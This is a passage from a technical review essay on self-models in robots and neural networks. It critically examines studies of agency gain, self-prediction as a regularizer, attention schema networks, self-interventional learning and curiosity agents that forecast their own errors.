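Robotics offers better evidence for a more modest kind of self-model. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) recorded the velocity, tilt, joint positions and joint speeds of simulated robots moving at random. A network then learned to predict the next readings from the current ones and the motor commands. An ordinary world model has the same training objective, but here it yields a model of the body because most of the readings measure the body.

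The robot then practiced inside its self-model. A reinforcement-learning program repeatedly chose a command, and the self-model predicted the resulting readings. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk this way, then learned to jump using the same self-model, with no new data about its movements.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also compared this method with reinforcement learning directly from the same amount of data. Across six robots, with 1,000 recorded states each, the self-model's advantage grew with the number of degrees of freedom (independent ways a robot can move). The fit was close ($R^2 = 0.90$), but there were only six robots, and they also differed in shape. On a real robot with 12 motors, the self-model improved performance by 3,000 percent, but the robot trained without one never walked, so almost any success would be a huge percentage improvement. The training data also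 came partly from a motion-capture system, so the robot didn't learn about itself from its own sensors alone.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say that self-modeling separates the self from the task. But their method separates from the task everything that stays the same when the reward changes, including the floor. If the floor became slippery, the self-model would make wrong predictions even though the robot hadn't changed.

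Self-models have also helped robots recover from damage such as the loss of a leg. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described in 2006. Its program used a simulator with built-in laws of mechanics to build a physical model of the robot that was good enough to plan a walking gait. If such a robot loses a leg, the old model stops matching the sensor readings. The program can then look for a model that does match and use it to plan a new gait.

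In 2019 Kwiatkowski and Lipson built a self-model accurate enough to plan several tasks, though for a much simpler robot than those of 2022. Chen and colleagues' self-model predicts which points in space a robot's body fills, which could provide another way to detect damage. After an accident, a camera would show empty space where the model predicts an arm.

Whether such robots pass the tracking test depends on what changes. The self-model takes joint readings as input, so its prediction for a given command changes with the robot's posture, such as when a leg is bent. If the robot loses a leg, however, a network with fixed weights and no memory will keep predicting the movements of an intact robot until someone retrains it. The 2006 approach can pass in this case if the search for a new body model counts as normal operation rather than retraining. A network with memory could pass more clearly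 by inferring from the robot's last few movements what its body can now do.

Even then, it could confuse a change in its body with a change in the world. Suppose a full push normally turns the cart's wheels once and moves the cart 10 centimeters.

| What has changed | Command | Turns of the wheels | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full push | 1 | 10 cm |
| The motor has lost half its strength | Full push | 0.5 | 5 cm |
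| There is ice on the track | Full push | 1 | 5 cm |

A program with access only to its commands and the cart's position can learn to predict that the cart will move 5 centimeters, but it can't distinguish a weak motor from a slippery track. It also needs a sensor on the wheels to do that.

Proprioception is the sensing of the body's own position and movement, and the reading from the wheels plays a similar role. The nervous system also uses a copy of a motor command, called an efference copy, to predict what the movement will feel or look like, so the brain can discount those sensations. When you look to the left, for example, the image slides across your retina, but the room seems to stay still. If you gently push the side of your eye with a finger, the room seems to move because there is no matching command to the eye muscles.

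SPR and other action-conditioned world models take the system's action as an input, which is something like an efference copy. This input specifies the action the system commanded, but not whether the body carried it out.

None of these signals describes the activity inside the network. If engineers replaced the robot's controller with a different program that sent the same commands, the joint readings would stay the same, and so would the self-model's training targets.

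### Using an action and encoding it

A predictor can take a system's actions into account without the system keeping any record that it is acting. Ye (2026), an independent researcher, tries to measure this difference in the preprint *From Prediction to Self*, using a recurrent network with 192 units. The network observes four signals made of sine waves and noise. Its action is a number $a$, which adds $2a$ to the first signal and doesn't affect the other three.

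Two predictors read the network's state $h$ and predict the next values of the signals. One of them also receives the action, as an efference copy. Ye defines agency gain as the difference between their squared errors:

$$\mathcal{A} = \text{Err}_{\text{world}} - \text{Err}_{\text{self}},$$

where $\text{Err}_{\text{self}}$ belongs to the predictor that receives the action. If the two are otherwise equally good, it is easy to work out what the difference should be. The best that the predictor without the action can do is to assume the average action for the current state, so

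$$\mathcal{A} = 4\operatorname{Var}(a \mid h).$$

If the network chooses between +1 and −1 by tossing a coin, agency gain is 4. If the action is always 1, agency gain is zero. It is also zero if the action varies but can be predicted exactly from the network's state, because the predictor that isn't given the action can then infer it. So agency gain measures how much the action affects the signals and how hard the action is to predict from the state, which is quite different from self-knowledge.

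Ye's results fit this analysis. Knowing the action removed 98.8 percent of the prediction error when the actions were random and 80.7 percent after the network had learned a policy. When Ye trained the policy by gradient descent to increase agency gain directly, the action settled at a nearly constant value, and knowing it no longer improved prediction.

To check that the network's own causal role matters, Ye compares the network with a control in which random noise replaces its actions. The noise has the same mean, variance and persistence over time as the actions, but doesn't depend on the network's state. After Ye disconnected the actions for 2,000 steps, the original network recovered 74.8 percent of its earlier accuracy and the control recovered 57.2 percent.

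In one version, Ye used labels to train the recurrent network to encode whether it was currently acting. A classifier given the network's state reached 95.3 percent accuracy, compared with 91.9 percent for the control. Ye then removed this training signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was then 94.9 percent for the original network and 53.9 percent for the control, which is close to guessing.

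Ye concludes that a self-representation lasts only when it is useful for prediction. I doubt the experiment shows this. Ye froze all the weights for those 5,000 steps, and a frozen network computes the same thing with or without labels, so removing the labels can't have erased the control's encoding. Perhaps the control had been accurate only because training kept correcting it, and the tracking test excludes that kind of adaptation through retraining. Also, in the architecture Ye describes, error signals from the predictors stop before they reach the recurrent network, so usefulness for prediction couldn't have shaped the encoding directly.

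Encoding the action may have had predictive value in the control, though Ye says it had none. The method, as Ye describes it, cuts the link from the network's state to the action. If the noise still affected the first signal, knowing when the noise was on would have helped to predict that signal.

Another experiment tested whether the network remembered its past actions. Ye labeled each moment as "acting", "recently acted" (the 50 steps after a period of action) or "quiet", and trained the network to encode these categories. A simple classifier applied to the network's state recognized only 12.3 percent of the "recently acted" moments. Ye calls this the encoding gap, because the network uses its actions to make predictions but its state contains no readable record of them.

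Remembering a finished action would hardly have improved the network's predictions, because in this experiment an action changes the signal immediately and has no later effect. A good compressor would discard such a record, so the result doesn't count against Schmidhuber's argument. If a push kept the cart rolling for 50 steps, some trace of the push would be worth keeping.

More surprisingly, training with labels didn't help. This may be partly because Ye's training method blocks error signals from traveling back through earlier time steps, and recurrent networks usually learn what to remember from those signals. Ye argues instead that the information is absent from the state, because a more powerful classifier recognized only 1.4 percent of the moments. But that classifier had collapsed into giving the most common answer, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is absent. A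 readout that averaged the state slowly over time reached 34 percent.

Ye then gave the network one more input, a running trace of how strongly it had been acting:

$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t| .$$

Recognition rose from 12.3 to 56.5 percent. Ye calls the trace proprioceptive feedback, but it is computed from the command, not measured from a body, so it is closer to an efference copy with a memory. The trace alone also nearly determines the correct answer, because it shrinks by 5 percent a step once the action stops and has fallen to about 8 percent of its starting value by the end of the "recently acted" period. Measuring what the network adds would require comparing it with a classifier given only the trace.

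Knowing the action gave almost the same advantage with the trace (80.7 percent) as without it (81.1 percent). This supports a narrower version of Ye's claim. A system can use its current action to predict the world even if its state keeps no lasting record that it acted.

Ye acknowledges that the signals are simple and that the system can't identify which other agent caused a change. The experimenter supplied the labels for "acting", and Ye used several random starting points only when comparing ways to choose actions. Ye also cites a later study by Han that rebuilds the two-predictor comparison with spiking neurons and, by Ye's account, extends the work to how an agent assigns credit for outcomes, which is a separate question from whether the encoding lasts.

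### Robot state as an input to JEPA models

Ye's trace shows that an extra input can greatly change what a network's state contains, and some JEPA world models receive extra inputs about the robot, such as the gripper's position in V-JEPA 2-AC. This reading is not itself a self-model, because it comes from the robot's instruments and the network didn't have to learn it. The predictor has to predict only the next frame's embedding, not the next reading.

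The robot's arm is usually in the image, so learning how it will look after a given command from a given position helps in predicting the image's embedding. A predictor that has learned this has a partial model of the body. That model can include only what the frozen encoder retains, and an encoder can lose a lot of information. In LeWorldModel, for instance, probes recovered the gripper's position well but its rotation poorly.

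Suppose engineers fitted a longer gripper but left the position reading and the command unchanged. The predictor could adjust only if the frames showed the new gripper and its training had prepared it for grippers of different lengths. Planning again after each movement would hide some of the errors, since the next frame shows where the arm ended up, so the robot could still reach its goal with an outdated model of its body.

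A world model can also output information about the robot. In their audit of world models, Wang and colleagues check for five features of a simulator's interface, including "ego information", sensor output and reward. A model could give its user ego information without using it for anything itself.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues, 2026) includes the robot's state in both the input and the target of its world model's predictions. The encoder takes the positions of blocks on a table together with the robot's state, and the model predicts the embedding of the next such observation, using the same type of loss as LeWorldModel. However, each prediction covers a complete skill, such as moving a block, and the robot is at rest at the beginning and the end. Predictions skip the 256 control steps in between, so the model has little opportunity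 to learn how the arm moves.

The world model can also learn how the system tends to carry out its skills. A separate policy turns each chosen skill into motor commands, and the world model predicts what happens when that policy runs. If the policy tends to knock over towers, a world model trained on its executions should predict fallen towers.

In two versions of the system, a classifier also learns from the policy's own attempts. It predicts whether a skill will have its intended effect in the current situation, and the planner uses these predictions to filter out unsuitable skills. Such information seems to matter. A version with hand-written skill labels and rules succeeded in more than 90 percent of tasks that needed up to six skills, and Matoses Gimenez and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to information about which actions were applicable.

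The classifier is closer to a self-model than the robot-state input is, because it carries information about what this particular policy can do and the system uses that information to choose actions. But if researchers installed a better policy, the classifier would keep rejecting skills that only the old policy got wrong, so it would fail the tracking test.

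## What happens when a network is trained to predict its own internal activity?

The classifiers in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* predict their own hidden activations, whereas a robot's joint readings and a planner's list of failed skills describe what a system does. Premakumar, Graziano and colleagues hypothesized that this extra task would make the networks simpler, because simple activity is easier to predict. They did not particularly expect it to improve the networks' answers.

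### Three classifiers with an extra output

The smallest networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. One hidden layer feeds an output layer that normally produces ten scores, one per digit. If the hidden layer has 64 units, the self-modeling version produces 74 numbers: the ten scores and a guess at each of the 64 activations. Write $a$ for the $n$ activations and $\hat a$ for the guesses. The loss is

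$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + w_s L_s, \qquad L_s = \frac{1}{n}\,\|\hat a - a\|^2,$$

where $L_c$ is the usual classification loss, and $w_c$ and $w_s$ set the balance between the tasks. No stop-gradient holds $a$ constant, so training can lower $L_s$ either by improving the guesses or by changing the activations. The hypothesis needs the activations to change.

| Task | Network | Activations predicted | $w_s$ |
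|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | The hidden layer | 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | ResNet-18 with an added layer of 2,000 units | The added layer and its input | 0.5, 1 or 2 |
| IMDB (positive and negative film reviews) | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units | The hidden layer | 100 or 500 |

The researchers trained each version ten times. Before measuring complexity, they removed the extra outputs so that the networks they compared had the same shape.

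Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. One is the spread of the weights in the final layer, since most inputs have little effect on a unit whose incoming weights are mostly near zero. The other is the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which roughly measures how many parameters affect the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$. If the loss rises as $u^2+v^2$ around the best setting, the settings within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss fill an area proportional to $\varepsilon$. If $v$ has no effect and the loss rises as $u^2$, they fill an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. The RLCT is the exponent of $\varepsilon$, so it is 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Nobody can calculate the RLCT exactly for a realistic network, so they estimated it by sampling weights near the trained ones, choosing the sampler settings partly by looking at the loss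 curves.

The spread of the weights and the RLCT were both lower with self-modeling on all three tasks. The RLCT fell further as $w_s$ rose, and so did the spread of the weights, though less consistently on CIFAR-10. Accuracy stayed about the same or dropped slightly on the two image tasks and rose slightly on the film reviews. However, MNIST networks with 64 or 128 hidden units often failed to learn the digits at all when $w_s$ was 20 or 50, and their RLCT estimates were meaningless because training had not reached a minimum.

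### Copying would be enough

The network can take a shortcut by copying. The output layer receives the same hidden activations it has to predict, so it can reproduce them perfectly by giving each prediction a weight of 1 from the unit it describes and 0 from every other unit, which is the identity matrix. The digit scores come from separate weights, so copying doesn't make classification worse. $L_s$ is then zero for every image and no longer pushes the network to simplify anything.

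In the LessWrong post *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the researchers report that the self-modeling weights $W$ tend toward the identity $I$, but $W-I$ does not approach zero. A commenter found this puzzling, since the identity is optimal and apparently has no drawback. The researchers replied that gradient descent finds local optima, and that the interaction between the two tasks complicates the loss landscape.

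That answer is hard to accept for a linear output layer. For any fixed set of activations, $L_s$ is a convex function of $W$ and has no inferior local optima to get stuck in. The activations do move during training, which complicates the path, but the gradient in the post suggests more mundane explanations. Leaving out the bias and constant factors, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial W} \propto (W - I)\,AA^\top,$$

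where $A$ holds the activations, one column per image. In directions where the activations are small, $AA^\top$ is small too, and $W$ learns slowly. And when activations are redundant, the identity isn't the only perfect answer. If two hidden units always have the same value, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

predicts both of them exactly, though it is nowhere near the identity. So a persistent gap between $W$ and $I$ doesn't show that the layer has found something other than copying. The size of the remaining prediction error would be more informative, but the researchers report accuracy and complexity instead.

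### Does the loss only shrink the activations?

The same commenter raised a more damaging objection. A network could lower its loss by always predicting that every activation is zero and learning to make its activations very small, without modeling anything. This would be a roundabout form of activation regularization, a standard technique that adds a penalty on the size of the activations, $\|a\|^2$, to the loss.

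A single hidden unit shows how close a self-prediction loss is to an activation penalty. If the unit's activation is $a$ and the network predicts it as $wa$, the loss is $(w-1)^2a^2$. Networks usually start with small random weights, and while $w$ is near zero, the loss is about $a^2$, the same as the activation penalty. Later, when $w = 0.5$ and $a = 10$, the loss is 25. Training can lower it by moving $w$ toward 1, but halving the activation also lowers it, to 6.25, even if $w$ stays the same. The loss stops favoring smaller activations only when $w$ reaches 1.

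The researchers conceded the resemblance. They had argued in the post that self-modeling differs from weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because its effect depends on the data, but the commenter pointed out that an activation penalty's effect does too. The researchers answered that self-modeling also responds to how the activations vary together, agreed that the comparison was a good idea, and promised to "report back". The 2024 preprint doesn't include the comparison, and the project page of AE Studio, the company that funded the work, doesn't mention one. The objection remains unanswered unless the journal version, published in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026, includes the comparison.

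The control's result is hard to predict because smaller hidden activations could either widen or narrow the distribution of final-layer weights. If the activations halve, the final layer needs weights twice as large to produce the same digit scores, which would widen the distribution. Premakumar and colleagues found that it narrowed. The classifier can be correct without producing the same scores, as long as the right digit scores highest. The gradient that reaches the final weights is also proportional to the activations, so small activations make those weights change more slowly, and they may have grown less after 50 passes through the data.

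Penalizing a network's activity can have benefits beyond reducing that activity. *Shaping dynamical neural computations using spatiotemporal constraints* (2023) describes an experiment in which Ali and colleagues gave a recurrent network sequences of handwritten digits and trained it only to keep the input to its units low. The paper lists this experiment among work that found computational benefits. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) proposes extra nodes that learn what range of activity is normal and penalize departures from it. Such a range is much less specific than a prediction of the activity for each image. The paper still predicts a regularizing effect, because the penalty discourages mappings more complicated than those the network already has.

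One way to prevent the shrinking is to standardize the activations before computing the loss. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) uses an auxiliary loss on hidden activations, but rescales each unit's values over a batch to have mean zero and a fixed spread, so the network has to change the shape of its activity, not just its scale. Always guessing zero would then give the same error however small the raw activations became. Premakumar and colleagues could rule out shrinking by standardizing their targets, although the output layer could still copy the activations.

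### A readout is not yet a model

A copying classifier does very well on the tracking test, in which the input stays fixed while the network changes. Suppose the input is an image of a 7, and someone switches off a hidden unit whose activation was 3. The output layer now receives 0 from that unit and predicts an activation of 0, with no retraining.

A voltmeter would also pass the tracking test, because a wire connects it to the thing it measures. If the wire is cut, it can't estimate the voltage, so I would call it a readout. A model carries some information about quantities that it isn't receiving. For example, it might predict the hidden activations from the image before the layer has computed them, or predict how they would change if a certain unit were off. The tracking test can therefore expose a stale self-model, but passing it doesn't establish that there is a model.

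The CIFAR-10 network has a slightly harder task. Its output layer receives the activations of the 2,000-unit layer and must also predict that layer's inputs. If the 2,000-unit layer is purely linear, as the paper's description suggests, this is still close to copying, because a standard ResNet-18 supplies 512 inputs, and a fixed matrix can generally recover 512 numbers from 2,000 different weighted sums of them. The forum post reports similar benefits when the targets were earlier layers, but gives no figures. Predicting earlier layers is more interesting because the layers in between discard information. Training could then reduce the error by keeping more of that information, or by simplifying the early layer until it contains only what later layers preserve.

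None of these classifiers uses its predictions. The researchers delete the extra outputs before measuring complexity, and the classifier works the same way without them. The deleted part is therefore not a self-model in the sense of a component that the system can use. The auxiliary task still shaped the remaining network's weights during training, and the evidence that this network is simpler doesn't depend on whether the task is called self-modeling.

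### Networks that predict their own attention

Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, is best known for attention schema theory, which holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of it, much like the model it keeps of the body's posture. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory identifies conscious awareness with this model of attention, so an AI system with an attention mechanism and a description of that mechanism might become conscious. The experiments below test more modest claims about control and cooperation. For these experiments, the model must be simplified, because a full copy of the attention scores wouldn't be a schema.

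Graziano and his coauthors also suspect that self-models are socially useful. A network that has learned to predict itself might be better at predicting others and, if it has become simpler, should be easier for others to predict. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) tested both ideas in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*.

The networks are transformers that divide a picture into 256 patches, and their attention scores measure how strongly each patch draws on the others. A schema network adds a recurrent module that takes these scores as input. One set of layers uses the module's output to set some of the scores to zero, which produces the network's final attention. Another set uses the same output to predict that final attention. The prediction counts for 5 percent of the loss. Control networks have ordinary attention and none of the added parts.

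The researchers first trained every network to sort pictures into categories such as golf balls and garbage trucks. They saved the attention scores of some networks, the senders, and made a scrambled copy of each record. They then trained only the final layers of other networks, the receivers, to tell real records from scrambled ones. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver is a control |
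|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender is a control | 54.6% | 52.8% |

The sender's schema made by far the bigger difference, which fits the idea that self-prediction makes a network easier to read. But the schema networks, unlike the control networks, also switch off some of their attention scores, which leaves patterns of zeros in their records. Scrambling would break up those patterns, and a receiver might learn to detect that. Separating the two explanations would require testing senders that switch off scores in the same way but never learn to predict their attention.

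The evidence that a schema helps a network read other networks is weaker. A schema raised the receiver's accuracy by 10 points with schema senders but by only 1.8 points, about the size of the statistical error, with control senders. A schema may therefore mostly help a network read others built like it. Farrell and colleagues also checked whether schema networks are simply better at learning any second task, and found no difference when the second task was another set of pictures. However, they estimated that this test had only an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

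They then had pairs of networks color in a picture together. On each turn both networks choose pixels without seeing the other's choice, and they share a reward of

$$R = \frac{0.5 \times \text{new pixels}}{1 + 1.7 \times \text{overlapping pixels}} .$$

Ten new pixels score 5 points if none overlap and 1.85 if one does, so anticipating the partner improves the score. Pairs in which both partners had a schema averaged 2.04, pairs in which only one did averaged 1.91, and pairs in which neither did averaged 1.76.

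In the mixed pairs, the schema network learned to color few pixels while its partner colored more and more. Farrell and colleagues conclude that the schema network had become predictable. It may have, but a partner that colors very little is easy to avoid even if its choices are unpredictable. The pairs with two schema networks are better evidence of coordination, because after about 15 rounds of training both networks colored more pixels per turn and their overlap still went down. As in the reading experiment, however, the schema networks had the extra switching mechanism as well as the prediction task.

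It's also unclear whether the networks use their predictions. Farrell and colleagues write that a schema network uses them to modify its attention, but in the architecture they describe, no part of the network takes the predicted attention as input. The prediction is computed from the same input that feeds the layers that switch scores on and off, so learning to predict can improve that shared input. If someone forced a switched-off score back on, the shared input for that picture would stay the same, so the prediction would too, and it would no longer match the network's attention.

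Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put the schema in the path of attention itself. Their module takes a transformer's raw attention scores and compresses them. It replaces the compressed version with the nearest entries in a limited codebook of learned patterns, then reconstructs the scores from those entries. The transformer adds the reconstruction to the original scores and attends according to the sum. The loss is

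$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{VQ}}),$$

where $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the squared error of the reconstruction and $L_{\text{VQ}}$ keeps the compressed scores close to the codebook.

The module comes closer to a usable self-model than either of the earlier designs, because the codebook makes exact copying difficult and the network acts on the reconstruction. If attention changes while the picture stays the same, the reconstruction can change too, provided the shift is large enough to select another codebook entry. A pattern unlike any in the codebook would be reconstructed as the nearest pattern it contains. Saxena and colleagues describe the module as predicting future attention, but their loss uses current attention as the target.

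They report higher accuracy and faster learning with vision transformers on several datasets, and better results on noisy images. Those gains may not come from self-modeling. Forcing attention scores through a small set of patterns would remove some noise whatever the patterns were for, and $L_{\text{recon}}$ is written without a stop-gradient, so it may also simplify the original scores. Training the same module on the task loss alone would show what the reconstruction loss contributes.

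### A system that disables its own parts

Copying can't help a system predict the effect of something that hasn't happened. Michał Tomaszewski's August 2026 preprint, *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, proposes a method for learning such effects, called Self-Interventional Learning. A program disables components of a network, records how much the output changes, and fits a model to predict the effects of untried interventions.

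The main experiments use an artificial circuit with 24 components, whose roles Tomaszewski knows and the program doesn't. The circuit turns random inputs into probabilities. The effect of an intervention, $C$, is the average squared change in those probabilities, divided by their normal variance. For a pair of components, the interesting quantity is how far the joint effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

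$$J_{ij} = C_{ij} - C_i - C_j .$$

Here are three kinds of pair, with invented numbers.

| Pair | Disable $i$ | Disable $j$ | Disable both | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Redundant (either one can do the job) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Synergistic (the job needs both) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |

The program always tests each of the 24 components on its own, plus some of the 276 possible pairs. When Tomaszewski raised the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56, the average error on untested pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883. These figures are averages over 30 newly generated circuits. A rule for choosing pairs that seemed informative did no better than choosing pairs at random.

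As a control, he shuffled the recorded effects among the 56 pairs before fitting the model. The error was 0.0740 with the shuffled effects and 0.0138 with the correct ones, so the model had learned which effect each intervention has, not just which effect sizes are common.

In a separate test on 20 circuits, the model got the sign of $J$ right for 58 of 60 redundant pairs, but for only 18 percent of synergistic ones. Adding the two separately measured effects predicted untested pairs more accurately than the learned model did, with an average error of 0.0039 against 0.0268, because most pairs barely interact. On a special set of pairs and substitutions that do interact, the learned model was more accurate, with an error of 0.0278 against 0.0538 for addition. Oddly, a model fitted without any pair experiments did better still on that set, with an error of 0.0208.

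Tomaszewski then tested whether the predictions are useful. The program had to disable one of six pairs and do as little damage as possible. Regret is 0 for the best choice and 1 for the worst. Random choice averaged 0.3826, including when the program had a fitted model and ignored it, and following the model's predictions reduced this to 0.2614. But choosing by addition, which Tomaszewski calls direct memory, averaged 0.2859, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Broken down by the kind of decision, the averages look very different:

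| Decisions that depend on | Learned model | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs | 0.012 | 0.329 |
| Synergistic pairs | 0.561 | 0.522 |
| No special interaction | 0.211 | 0.006 |

Using the model for redundant pairs and addition for the rest would give an average regret of about 0.18, but a program would need some information about the circuit's structure to identify which pairs are redundant. Neither method helps much with synergy, where addition counts the same damage twice and so overestimates the damage from pairs that cause little.

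The word "themselves" in the title could mislead, because the model consists of decision trees outside the circuit and a separate program carries out the interventions. An engineer with the same access could fit the same trees, and Tomaszewski says he isn't claiming a privileged way of knowing. But if the circuit, the trees and the rule for choosing pairs count as one system, that system does contain a component with information about its own workings, which it uses to choose pairs.

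Whether the program passes the tracking test would depend on which measurements it repeats. Suppose someone rewired a finished circuit so that two redundant components depended on each other. The trees predict from descriptions of the components. If these include measurements such as the effect of disabling each component alone, repeating the measurements could change the prediction without refitting the trees. If the program kept its old measurements, it would still treat the pair as redundant. Tomaszewski fits a new model to each circuit, so his experiments don't test this.

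He had earlier tried a related method on image classifiers. The program damaged parts of a network, learned which repairs would protect it, and made some of them permanent. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, choosing repairs by learned predictions gave 0.55 percentage points more accuracy after new damage than choosing the best of the repairs it had tried. On CIFAR-10, the difference was 0.03 points over 82 runs, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.37, and ordinary dropout, which involves no self-model, beat the learned method by 4.4 points. The predictions were still fairly accurate on CIFAR-10, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and the program had never tried 79 percent of the repairs it chose.

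## Which objectives tell a system about its own errors, returns and actions?

Tomaszewski's program had to disable parts of a network to learn about it. A learner that makes predictions can measure its own error more easily, by comparing each prediction with what then happened. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learns to forecast this error and uses the forecast to choose its actions.

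### An agent that looks for its own mistakes

The agent is a sphere with a camera in a simulated room 10 meters square. It can move, turn, and push or twist any visible object within 2 meters. The environment gives it no reward. Its world model learns "inverse dynamics", which means using the images before and after an action to infer what the action was.

A separate network, the self-model, receives the last two images and a proposed action $a$. It predicts how large the world model's loss will be at each of the next $T$ steps, as a probability for each of several ranges, and training corrects it once the true loss is known. The agent adds up the expected losses and favors actions with a high total:

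$$\sigma(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[L_{t+i} \mid o_{t-1}, o_t, a], \qquad \pi(a) \propto e^{\beta \sigma(a)} .$$

At first the agent mostly moved around, and the world model's loss fell as it learned the effects of that motion. The loss then rose again because the agent had begun to approach and push objects, which is harder to predict. In a room with two objects, the agent later brought them together when the self-model had a horizon of 40 steps, but never when the horizon was five steps.

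| | Random actions | Actions chosen with the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in view and in reach | 0.4% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy at inferring the force on an object | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy at inferring the twist on an object | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy at inferring forward motion, no object in reach | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy at recognizing which of 16 objects is in view | 12.3% | 28.5% |

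Seeking out errors helps only if the world model can learn from them. When Haber and colleagues froze the world model's encoder at random weights, the agent still had an object within reach in 47.9 percent of frames, but it inferred the force correctly only 33.1 percent of the time. None of their controls followed a fixed rule such as "approach the nearest object", so it's unclear how much the agent gains from forecasting its errors rather than just approaching objects. The agent's shift from moving around to pushing things is better evidence that its error forecasts changed as the world model improved.

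Haber and colleagues describe the self-model as representing the agent's awareness of its own internal state. That description seems too generous, because the self-model receives images and an action but no input from inside the world model. If someone replaced the trained world model with an untrained one, the self-model would make the same forecast from the same inputs until further training corrected it. The self-model therefore fails the tracking test, although its target is partly a fact about the system and the agent uses the forecast.

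### One image, two errors

Suppose two classifiers receive the same blurred frame and must classify the cart as on the left or on the right. The first assigns "left" a probability of 0.9, and the second assigns it 0.2. A common loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the correct answer.

| | Correct answer: left | Correct answer: right |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.11 | 2.30 |
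| Second classifier | 1.61 | 0.22 |

If the cart is on the left, the correct error forecast is 0.11 for one classifier and 1.61 for the other, although the image and label are identical. An error predictor that receives only the image can't be right about both. It can learn about one of them, and its weights then hold information about that classifier, much as an SPR predictor's weights hold information about one encoder. But the table's columns differ as much as its rows, because a classifier's error also depends on the correct answer and can't be computed from knowledge of the classifier alone.

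A predictor can do better if it also receives information from the learner. In *Know Thyself* (2010), Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans trained second-order networks to place a high or low wager on a first network's answer. They were modeling human awareness, including blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they can't see. In one design, the first network tries to reproduce its input, and the second receives the difference between the input and the attempt. Damage to the first network increases this difference, which can lower the wager without retraining. This is largely because the wiring computes the difference, and the second network only has to learn how small it must be to justify a high wager.

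Yoo and Kweon removed that advantage in *Learning Loss for Active Learning* (2019), where the predictor has to estimate the loss on images that have no label yet. Their small module reads activations from several layers of a classifier. Because losses shrink as the classifier improves, they train the module to rank images rather than to predict exact values. For two images where the first has the higher loss, the module's own loss is

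$$\max\bigl(0,\; \xi - (\hat\ell_1 - \hat\ell_2)\bigr),$$

which is zero once the first prediction exceeds the second by a margin $\xi$. The program then asks people to label the images with the highest predicted losses. Since the module reads activations, its prediction can change when the classifier does. It may not change correctly, because a damaged classifier can produce activations unlike any the module saw in training.

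The predictor can also receive information about the learner's history. *DEUP* (2021), by Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, trains a second model to predict a first model's error on new data, then subtracts an estimate of the error due to noise. Because the first model keeps changing as it gets more data, the error predictor also receives inputs such as the density of training data near the new example. If the first model gets more examples of blurred carts, the density there rises and the predicted error can fall without any change to the error predictor's weights. The predictor would not detect errors caused by damage to the first model's weights, since the density would stay the same.

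### Curiosity, noise and learning progress

Haber's agent is vulnerable to what researchers call the white-noise problem. If it presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays put however hard the agent pushes, so nobody could infer the force from the images. The world model's loss on this action never falls, so an agent that seeks high loss has a reason to keep pressing.

BYOL-Explore, a 2022 method by Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, is exposed to it too. It trains an encoder and a world model by latent prediction, in the manner of BYOL, and rewards the agent with the same prediction error that it uses as the training loss. If $z'$ is the next embedding and $\hat z$ the prediction, the average error splits into two parts:

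$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z'\|^2 = \|\hat z - \mathbb{E}[z']\|^2 + \operatorname{Var}(z').$$

The first part of the reward comes from the learner's ignorance, which training can remove. The second comes from noise, which training can't remove as long as the encoder keeps recording it. The agent receives only the sum, so a high reward could mean that it has found something to learn or that it is observing noise.

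Predicting embeddings instead of pixels may reduce the problem, because an encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In the linear theory, a lamp switched on or off by a coin toss has an eigenvalue of zero, so a small encoder would drop it first. Haber and colleagues tried predicting embeddings in one version of their agent but were unsure whether this fully solved the problem. That agent had an object within reach in only 12.8 percent of frames.

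Learning progress is a different signal, which Schmidhuber and, later, Oudeyer and colleagues developed. It compares the learner before and after an update on the same data $D$:

$$\text{progress} = L(\theta_{\text{old}}, D) - L(\theta_{\text{new}}, D).$$

Suppose the cart program can either watch the coin-toss lamp or try a lever whose effect it doesn't yet know. Each try halves its error in predicting the lever's effect.

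| | First try | Second try | Third try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error on the lever | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
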